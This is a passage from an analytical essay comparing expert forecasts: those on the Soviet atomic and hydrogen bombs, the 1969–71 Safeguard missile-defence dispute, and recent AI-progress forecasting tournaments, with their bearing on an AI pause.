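The figure for the specialists on Soviet politics comes from *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution. These specialists did better than Groves but worse than most of the physicists in the table. Not all physicists did well, though. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted six years later that this was a bad guess. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might take six years, which was less accurate than the forecast in the Franck Report he had signed that June.

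Marginal Revolution also credits the Air Force with being the only institution to get the date right. But the CIA's memorandum of July 1948 records that Air Force intelligence had examined the estimate and agreed with it. Gordin points out that the Air Force, which would deliver American nuclear weapons, had an interest in predicting an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, preferred to predict a late one. Even if the Air Force was right, this interest may have shaped its forecast.

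In September 1945 the acting Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, told Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that the best-qualified experts expected a Russian bomb in anything from four to twenty years. He considered even twenty years a short time in international politics, so he wanted the United States to approach Russia whichever estimate was correct. The approach might lead to an offer of a conditional pause, in which the United States would stop making and developing atomic bombs if Russia and Britain did the same.

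### Why the estimates differed

Forecasters disagreed partly about what it meant to have a bomb. Gordin notes that they rarely specified whether they meant the scientific knowledge, a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Franck and his colleagues were also vague, giving other nations three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. Anyone scoring their forecast has to assume that the first figure refers to a first bomb. People also gave the same estimate of "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, without subtracting the time that had passed.

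#### Secrecy

The Franck group thought secrecy could protect the monopoly for only a few years. Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and they could retrace the American steps even if the United States concealed everything. Many other physicists agreed, because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos.

Groves also expected the Russians to master the physics quickly. He told the Senate they would need about two years to reach the point where they could start developing plants. But he apparently left the Soviet spies inside his own project out of his forecast, though he knew more about them than anyone else making estimates. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter ones were nearer the truth.

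#### Uranium

Groves was confident partly because the British and American governments had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. He couldn't share this, and when a senator asked about raw materials, he refused to discuss them in an open hearing. The senators therefore heard his estimate without one of its main assumptions, and a novice who followed Goldman's advice to compare the experts' arguments would have been comparing incomplete ones.

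The Franck group didn't know how much uranium the Soviet Union had found. They reasoned that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land very likely had large deposits, so American security shouldn't depend on its having none. This simple argument led to a better forecast than the detailed evidence the CIA relied on.

The CIA's error about the Soviet bomb was largely an error by scientists. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the analysts responsible were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium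 metal from ore, and no other use required so much of it.

The analysts calculated that this was enough calcium to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. They decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore for a programme of that size, so they kept their estimate. In fact, the Soviet Union had been mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals since 1946. Steury suggests that people used to hard scientific data may have discounted reports from informants. Experience in intelligence work might have helped the analysts more than further training in physics.

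As the analysts learned more, their forecasts became more precise and less accurate. In October 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb. By December 1947 they were almost certain that there would be no bomb before 1951. If "almost certain" meant 95%, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Five days before the Soviet test in August 1949, they repeated for the last time that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

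#### Industry

Groves based his estimate mainly on industrial capacity. He told the senators that the plutonium works at Hanford had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors, and he suspected that scientists gave shorter estimates because they knew less about the industrial problems. He had also consulted manufacturers. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that a DuPont official doubted the Russians would "live long enough" to build such a plant, even with the blueprints.

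But not all the manufacturers supported Groves. DuPont's president told the Interim Committee in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming it had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought that with German help the Soviets could have a different kind of plant fully working in about three years. After the meeting, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee put the American lead in production facilities at three to ten years. Groves stuck to a higher figure than most of the people he had asked. Houghton thinks his mistake was to assume the Soviet Union would build a bomb the same way as the United States.

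Gordin is more generous to Groves. As Groves expected, the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the project more than anything else. But he didn't account for Stalin's ability to take resources from a poor population, strip factories from Eastern Europe and suppress any unrest. On this account, the physicists' estimates were closer partly by luck, because they underrated the industrial difficulties and Stalin's methods then offset much of that error.

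Groves handled the political question badly before the Senate. He said that no country was rich enough to start such a project without affecting its economy. McMahon answered that an American attaché had once predicted there would be no war because Hitler couldn't afford one. Groves still thought other nations would have to consider how far to cut their people's rations and how much to borrow from America. McMahon, a lawyer by training, understood better than Groves, an engineer, how much a dictator might spend.

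Technical forecasts went wrong in two ways. The CIA's physicists and engineers misread technical evidence, while Groves read much of his correctly but misjudged the Soviet government. A specialist on the Soviet Union might not have corrected him, since many of them still expected in 1948 that the country would need five to ten more years to build a bomb.

The Franck group's success is also hard to interpret, because one accurate forecast can't show that a group was well calibrated. If ten groups had each picked a different year from 1946 to 1955, one of them would have been right, however little it knew. Another of the Franck group's forecasts was poor. The group wrote that in ten years an atomic bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, but the first American test produced roughly that force five weeks later.

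### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test raised the question of whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee, and Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi were members.

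They did roughly what Ballantyne recommends for people who must judge questions outside their field. At their meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949 they heard from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on Russia. They consulted the commission's intelligence staff too. All eight members present then advised against a crash programme.

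The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. This technical forecast proved accurate. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device three years later, in November 1952, and had bombs that aircraft could carry by 1954.

The members disagreed over how firmly the country should commit itself to not building the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought it should never build one, and hoped that its example would help to limit war. They didn't think an American programme would deter the Russians from pursuing their own. They argued that if the Russians built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb.

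Fermi and Rabi, the minority, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they linked American renunciation to inviting other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. They had some grounds for this, since Truman had announced the Soviet atomic test less than a month after it happened. Time's *Striking Twelve* described how American aircraft patrolling near the Soviet Union could collect radioactive dust in their filters, a method that can detect an explosion but not the years of laboratory work before it.

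The majority argued that restraint would add little risk even if Stalin ignored it, because atomic bombs would still deter an attack. In terms of the formula for the value of a pause, their claim was that b, the risk added if the rival doesn't comply, was small. Fermi and Rabi relied more on q, the chance that the rival would comply, or at least on catching Stalin in time if he didn't.

Officials who wanted the weapon thought b was large. The Joint Chiefs considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States had none. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, doubted that anyone could persuade a hostile power to disarm by example. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, describes an alliance between the military and Congress in favour of the bomb. McMahon was one of the bomb's strongest supporters. Truman ordered the work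 to go ahead on 31 January 1950.

Both the scientists and the policy specialists were divided. Kennan, who knew the Soviet Union far better than Acheson did, opposed the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence, who had sat with Oppenheimer and Fermi on the Scientific Panel, lobbied for it, as did the physicist Edward Teller. A president who had decided to follow the scientists, or the experts on Russia, would still have had to choose among them.

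The available Soviet evidence supports Acheson's doubt that Stalin would have matched American restraint. Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision, so their programme was not simply a reply to his. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the work in 1948 and later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

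This counts heavily against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. It counts less against the majority's position, which allowed for a Soviet bomb and held that the United States could live with one. Whether the majority were right depends on how Stalin would have behaved if he alone had the weapon, and Sakharov's remarks don't settle that. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device that used some fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so an American delay of a year or two might have done little harm, but a longer one might have left Stalin's successors with the only hydrogen bombs.

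Sakharov was also a young physicist in 1949 who had no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was recalling the matter decades later. His judgement is better informed than an American's would be, but no one can test it, because the United States never made the offer. Even if he was right about Stalin, a refusal in 1950 would not show that the Soviet Union could never accept limits. In 1963, ten years after Stalin's death, it signed a treaty with the United States and Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

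## The missile-defence dispute of 1969 to 1971 and the attempt to rule on expertise

The physicists of the 1945 Scientific Panel had disclaimed any special competence in politics while giving advice on it. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter turned their disclaimer into a general argument in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", a 1963 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that strategy is a separate empirical discipline and that eminence in physics doesn't make someone an authority on it. Someone who knows how a warhead works can't calculate from that alone how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, which depends on where the bombers are, how much warning they get and what the attacker chooses to hit.

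One of Wohlstetter's targets was C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a scientist. In 1960 Snow had warned that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years if the arms race continued. Wohlstetter thought Snow was claiming the authority of science for a guess about politics. No country used a nuclear weapon in those ten years, so a forecast of 100% would get the worst possible Brier score. But the forecast depended on the arms race continuing, and Snow's defenders could say that the 1963 test ban changed its course. Even if the forecast simply failed, one scientist's overconfidence doesn't show that strategists forecast any better.

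In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), Wohlstetter recalls leaving mathematical logic after nearly a decade and resolving not to write about methodology, for fear that he would never learn any social science. Having changed fields himself, he could hardly object to newcomers unless they hadn't studied the subject, and in 1969 he faced opponents who had studied it for years.

### The Safeguard debate

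An antiballistic missile, or ABM, shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. At a meeting in January 1967, President Johnson asked all the past and current presidential science advisers and heads of Pentagon research whether a nationwide ABM defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether to build it. They unanimously said no, according to *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972). That September the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a lighter system against China, and people near Boston and Chicago protested when the Army began acquiring sites there. In March 1969 President Nixon regrouped essentially the same weapons into a system called Safeguard, intended mainly to protect the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their underground silos.

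The Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard that August, splitting 51 to 50 with the vice-president's vote included. According to *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a 1982 retrospective, the public had never before heard the full technological arguments for such a decision.

The leading opponents included George Rathjens, who had run a division that evaluated weapons systems; Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser; and the physicist Steven Weinberg. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed Safeguard, also counts a former deputy director of the CIA among the opponents. By 1971 Rathjens was a visiting professor of political science, while Wohlstetter, the critic of physicists, was a former logician. Their degrees would have been little help to someone who wanted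 to defer to the strategist over the scientist.

### Five per cent or twenty-five

Wohlstetter estimated that a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s might leave only 5% of the Minuteman missiles intact, and Rathjens estimated 25%. Both assumed an attack by the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. The Nixon administration suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 SS-9s by then, each carrying three 5-megaton warheads that it could aim at separate silos, for a total of 1,260 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos.

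A simplified calculation, which neither man made, shows how the gap could arise. Suppose that 80% of the warheads work (an invented figure) and that a working warhead destroys its silo 95% of the time, as Wohlstetter assumed. If Soviet planners fix every target in advance, 740 silos get one warhead and 260 get two. A silo's chance of surviving one warhead is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.24, and its chance of surviving two is 0.24 squared, or about 0.06. About 193 of the 1,000 silos, or 19%, would survive.

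If the planners can see which missiles fail and send others to the same targets, a tactic called reprogramming, their 1,008 working warheads are enough to put one on every silo, and only 5% of the silos survive. If a working warhead destroys its silo 85% of the time instead of 95%, because it is less accurate or the silo is stronger, the number of surviving silos rises again.

| | Working warhead destroys its silo 95% of the time | 85% of the time |
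|---|---|---|
| With reprogramming | 5% survive | 15% survive |
| Without reprogramming | 19% survive | 26% survive |

Changing two assumptions is therefore enough to turn Wohlstetter's result into roughly Rathjens's. Doty remarks that the calculation needs only high-school mathematics, and that the two men would have got the same answer from the same assumptions. The assumptions were harder to check. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, later tried to reconstruct how each witness had reached his figure.

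Wohlstetter told the Senate that there were "very familiar, well-known methods" of reprogramming. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to think the Soviet Union used them and doubted that the United States did. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), the physicist Richard Garwin pointed out that the Pentagon had considered the method for Minuteman and rejected it. Soviet crews might have had to work out a new flight path for each replacement missile within seconds.

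Two defenders of Wohlstetter, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, denied that his result depended on reprogramming. They wrote that he had got essentially the same answer by assuming no reprogramming and more one-megaton warheads on each missile, and that his opponents had never addressed that version. If they were right, the dispute was partly about how many warheads an SS-9 could carry. But that number was also a guess about what Soviet engineers would achieve in six years. Knowledge of missiles or of Soviet planning could narrow the guess, but neither camp had data that would settle the question.

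### The question the Senate had to answer

Doty divides the decision on Safeguard into three questions: whether the American deterrent needed the protection, whether Safeguard would provide it, and whether having the system would serve a political goal worth the price and the risk. He observes that scientists who supported Safeguard concentrated on the need for it, while its opponents concentrated on whether it would work. Hardly anyone seriously challenged the administration's political argument that Safeguard would be a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

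Rathjens told senators that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s. He mainly objected that Safeguard would then add "very, very little" protection. An attacker could disable the system by destroying its few large, expensive radars. It also had few interceptors, so a somewhat larger Soviet force could exhaust them. Against a much smaller force, enough Minuteman missiles would survive without Safeguard. Doty concluded that Safeguard could help only against a narrow range of threats, somewhere around 500 SS-9s, and that the Soviet Union could defeat the system by waiting until it had more missiles.

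This argument doesn't depend on whether 5% or 25% of the missiles would survive undefended. Wolfgang Panofsky, another physicist who testified against the system, complained at the time that the quarrel over those figures had obscured the main issue. He thought it mattered far more how many SS-9s the Soviet Union would really have and how few interceptors Safeguard provided.

Hoeber and McGarvey, on Wohlstetter's side, fairly argued in reply that the opponents assumed the Soviet force would improve while the American defence stayed fixed, although the United States could have expanded Safeguard as the threat grew. Whether expanding it was worthwhile depends on which side could add to its forces more cheaply. The opponents thought a different system with smaller radars would provide the defence at lower cost.

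### A professional society judges the witnesses

Operations research applies mathematical analysis to practical decisions, and it grew out of military work in the Second World War. In November 1969 Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America, asked the society to examine his opponents' professional conduct, and its council agreed within days. Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg refused to take part because they weren't members, while Wohlstetter, their chief opponent, was. The council published the findings of its six-man committee in September 1971, although five council members objected in writing.

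The committee described the opponents' analyses as often "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". It praised Wohlstetter's calculation and criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. According to a hostile article by the columnist Joseph Alsop, which appears in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971), the committee also found that Rathjens had left out data that would have weakened his case, and that Wiesner and Weinberg had claimed official backing for calculations that had none.

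Some of the errors mattered. According to Hoeber and McGarvey, the three scientists had made defending Minuteman look more expensive than it was by counting the cost of all 12 Safeguard sites, although the system had other purposes. Rathjens admitted to a smaller mistake: he had said that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had allowed for 15% of failures that it couldn't replace.

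The three scientists answered in a 26-page statement. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) quotes them calling the inquiry "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of. Their anger is understandable, but less biased critics of the inquiry had better arguments.

In a letter to the society's journal, Douglas Brooks approved of the general guidelines for analysts but thought the committee had chosen the wrong measure. The number of surviving Minuteman missiles matters only as part of a larger question, whether the United States could still retaliate with everything it had left, including its submarines. The committee acknowledged this near the end of its critique, where it called the debate's neglect of that question "a basic failure to deal with a most fundamental issue". Garwin noted that it gave the point less than two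 pages, after some 60 pages on the conduct of individuals. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, replied that a full investigation would have been far beyond the committee's means. That explains the narrow scope, but it doesn't justify publishing a verdict that readers would apply to the whole debate.

#### The burden of proof

The committee also proposed that, in such debates, supporters of an ABM should show that it would be desirable in a reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents must show that it would be undesirable in all of them. Garwin objected that nobody decides whether to buy insurance this way. Car insurance is worth having in some futures, but the decision to buy it depends on its price and on how likely those futures are.

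Garwin is right. Almost any weapon would be useful in some imaginable future, so under this rule a weapon's supporters nearly always win. The committee applied a similar standard to a possible Soviet tactic of exploding warheads over the silos to keep the American missiles from launching. It required sceptics to prove that no reasonable version of the tactic could succeed. Choosing who bears the burden of proof is a policy judgement, but the committee presented it as a matter of logic.

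#### Jurisdiction

Doty counted six people whose conduct the committee faulted, none of them a member of the society. He also thought almost none of the disputed points required skill in operations research, since most concerned how someone had read a graph or which data he had used. The journal's editor answered that Rathjens had for years listed operations analysis among his specialities in a directory of scientists. Edie added that statisticians may properly criticise anybody's statistics, whether or not that person claims to be a statistician.

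Edie's principle is sound and roughly matches what Ballantyne's account of trespassing requires. Anyone who uses a field's methods should expect its specialists to check the work. But the society also judged professional conduct, without having announced rules in advance. The Federation of American Scientists also reported that one committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate and that Rathjens had once removed him from a post. Alsop presented Berger as neutral and wrote that he had rebutted the charge of personal animus.

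The inquiry's report changed few minds. Among the people Doty knew who understood the issues well, all but one of the ABM's supporters favoured the report, and all of the ABM's opponents criticised it. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to congratulate the society, while Philip Morse, its first president, threatened to leave. But Doty noticed that experienced policymakers from other areas read the report carefully and concluded that there was a strong case against the scientists. These policymakers were in the position of Goldman's novice. They had learned who made mistakes in the calculations, but not whether Safeguard would work.

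### Whose predictions did better

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It limited each country to two defended sites, and they reduced this to one in 1974. The United States completed only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. It came into service in 1975, and Congress had it shut down within months.

Both sides could claim credit for the treaty, since opponents of the ABM had urged an agreement since the early 1960s and supporters had said that Safeguard would help to get one. Doty dates the shift in Soviet opinion to late 1967 and thinks that several years of private discussions greatly helped to bring it about. If that date is right, Soviet leaders were becoming willing to negotiate before Safeguard existed, though not before McNamara had announced its predecessor. Nobody can say what terms they would have accepted if the Senate had voted against Safeguard.

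The opponents had the stronger case on whether Safeguard was adequate. The Defense Department conceded in 1970 that the threat could grow considerably larger than the system was designed to handle, and that smaller radars would be a cheaper way to expand the defence. The Federation of American Scientists later claimed that the opponents had been right on all four major ABM issues, though it had chosen those issues itself.

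The forecasts of the Soviet threat are harder to score. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet archives, puts the number of separately aimed warheads deployed on Soviet land-based missiles at about 530 in 1975, about 1,270 in 1976 and about 2,070 in 1977. The administration's suggestion of 1,260 by the mid-1970s was therefore close, although the warheads were on newer missiles rather than the SS-9. The rapid growth also supports Doty's point that a defence suited to one size of attack would soon face a larger one.

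The Soviet warheads were much less dangerous to silos than the 1969 forecasts assumed. Most had a yield of 0.4 megatons, less than a tenth of the expected 5. Half could be expected to land within 650 to 700 metres of the target, whereas American intelligence had estimated about 470. Podvig calculates that it took Soviet missiles until 1991 to barely reach the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence thought they had in 1981.

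Wohlstetter later denied, in *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), that the United States systematically overestimated future Soviet forces. The warhead count for 1976 fits his view, but the accuracy figures don't. He could also say that his 5% was an estimate of what the Soviet Union might be able to do, not a prediction. Rathjens's 25% was probably nearer to what a real attack in the mid-1970s would have left, and by 1971 he thought it too low. But he too had told the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable during the 1970s, which was at least a decade too early on Podvig's evidence.

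## How well AI specialists have forecast AI and AI policy

The forecasts of 1945 and 1969 were made in political arguments, and scoring them requires guessing what some of the forecasters meant. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with questions written so that the answers could be scored later. From June to October, it asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

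Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting contest in a given year. They therefore have a track record in forecasting world politics, but not necessarily professional knowledge of it.

The institute looked for experts by writing to universities, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising online. It then screened the volunteers for relevant experience and classed 32 as AI experts. A group this small can't represent the whole field, and people already worried about AI were probably more likely to volunteer.

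Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then worked with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the two groups worked together in mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts once more. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate predictions and arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

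Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of argument, with prizes at stake, were meant to bring participants' views closer together but failed to do so. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, also found "minimal convergence of beliefs".

### How far apart the two groups were on the danger

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists median forecasts for human extinction caused by AI of 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

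A gap of this size can determine whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose that a pause would remove a quarter of the extinction risk if rivals complied, that it would add 0.1 percentage points of risk if they didn't, and that delay would do harm equivalent to another 0.1 points (all three figures are invented). On the experts' estimate, compliance would reduce the risk by 0.75 points, and the pause would do more good than harm if the chance of compliance were above about 24%. On the superforecasters' estimate, compliance would reduce the risk by only 0.095 points, which is less than the harm from delay, so the pause would do more harm than good even if everyone complied.

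The medians look more precise than they are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and people who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower figures. The survey found that wording had substantial effects on AI researchers too, though specialists may be harder to sway. It concludes that AI researchers are not unusually skilled at forecasting in general, but that their knowledge of the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

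### The questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

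Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Three of the four questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
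|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the AI experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. That comparison is harsh, because nobody would naturally give one particular test score a 50% chance, but the Olympiad forecasts were poor even without it. The four results also aren't independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

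The AI experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. They probably knew something useful about AI, but the tournament's climate questions suggest another explanation, which is that experts tend to expect faster technological progress than superforecasters do. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

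In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may generally be optimistic about the technology they know best, and the AI specialists may just have happened to work in the field where progress sped up, but two fields are too few to tell.

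Individual forecasters of both kinds were also less accurate than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. A legislator would therefore do better to take the median of a group's forecasts than to rely on one eminent researcher.

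Forecasters seemed to do better in an earlier tournament. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes the contest, which the forecasting website Metaculus ran with the AI Index, a project that tracks progress in AI, from December 2018 to December 2019. Forecasters and researchers made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions of interest to the AI research community. Their average Brier score on the resolved questions was 0.146, about what someone would get by giving the right answer a 62% probability every time. But many questions were still open, and the score doesn't separate AI researchers from other participants.

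#### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero. People who gave a high chance of catastrophe did about as well on those questions as people who gave a low one. The institute therefore couldn't use the short-run scores to decide whose estimates of long-run danger to trust, as it had hoped to do.

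This track record doesn't help a novice choose between 3% and 0.38%, although Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. The result isn't conclusive. Participants' scores were close together and only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The result will be better evidence of who understands AI's capabilities than of who understands its dangers, because an AI can be very capable without causing a catastrophe.

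### The monthly panel since 2025

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects monthly forecasts from people policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

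The panel's experts have continued to underestimate progress. In November and December 2025 they forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

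A reader of that article objected that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. That is a fair warning about small tests, but the experts had allowed five years for a result that came almost at once.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes a similar case. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the highest measurement was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks.

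Superforecasters no longer predict slower AI progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These dates are late partly because the definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

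Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their 2022 forecasts had been worse than the experts', so they had more to correct.

#### What the errors imply for a pause

Someone who underestimates AI progress will also underestimate its danger, according to experts' own estimates. In the spring of 2026 the panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament, under different speeds of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

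This raises r, the risk that a pause could remove. It probably raises c as well, because a year's delay may postpone more cures if AI is improving faster than expected. The experts' errors are therefore a reason to decide sooner, but they don't show whether to pause.

The errors also make the leaders of AI companies look better, since they have predicted much faster progress than the panel. But many of the leaders' statements are too vague to score. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A Brier score requires a numerical probability, and Musk didn't give one. In January 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, but he gave no probability and no test for whether the prediction had come true.

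Even the institute misread a forecast in November 2025, when it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world. An expert who was certain that the share would be 23% and one who was merely guessing would give the same answer. The institute corrected its wording.

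### Computer scientists and policy specialists on the same questions

LEAP breaks down its forecasts by type of expert, and computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy professionals expect much the same future for AI. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of groups on questions about AI progress. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

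Most of the disagreement among the experts is within professions. A quarter of them expect that by 2040 AI-discovered drugs will bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs, and another quarter expect less than 10%. Knowing that an expert is a computer scientist barely helps predict which of these groups she is in. This pattern also weakens the popular suspicion that people at AI companies are unusually bullish about AI, at least for those on the panel.

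The finding has limits that matter for a pause, because it compares the four groups' forecasts with each other and so can't show which group is more accurate. All four groups could agree and still underestimate progress.

LEAP's policy members work on AI policy at organisations such as RAND, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment, so they have probably read much of the same evidence as the computer scientists. Their answers suggest that policy people who study AI come to expect roughly what AI researchers expect. A specialist on China or a retired arms inspector who had never studied AI might answer very differently, but LEAP has no separate group for them.

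### Forecasts about governments

No published study appears to compare AI researchers and policy specialists on scored forecasts of AI policy. Such a comparison would be especially useful in the debate over a pause, where critics say that AI researchers misjudge governments. Scoring both groups on the same questions about laws, export controls and treaties could show whether the critics are right and whether policy specialists do any better.

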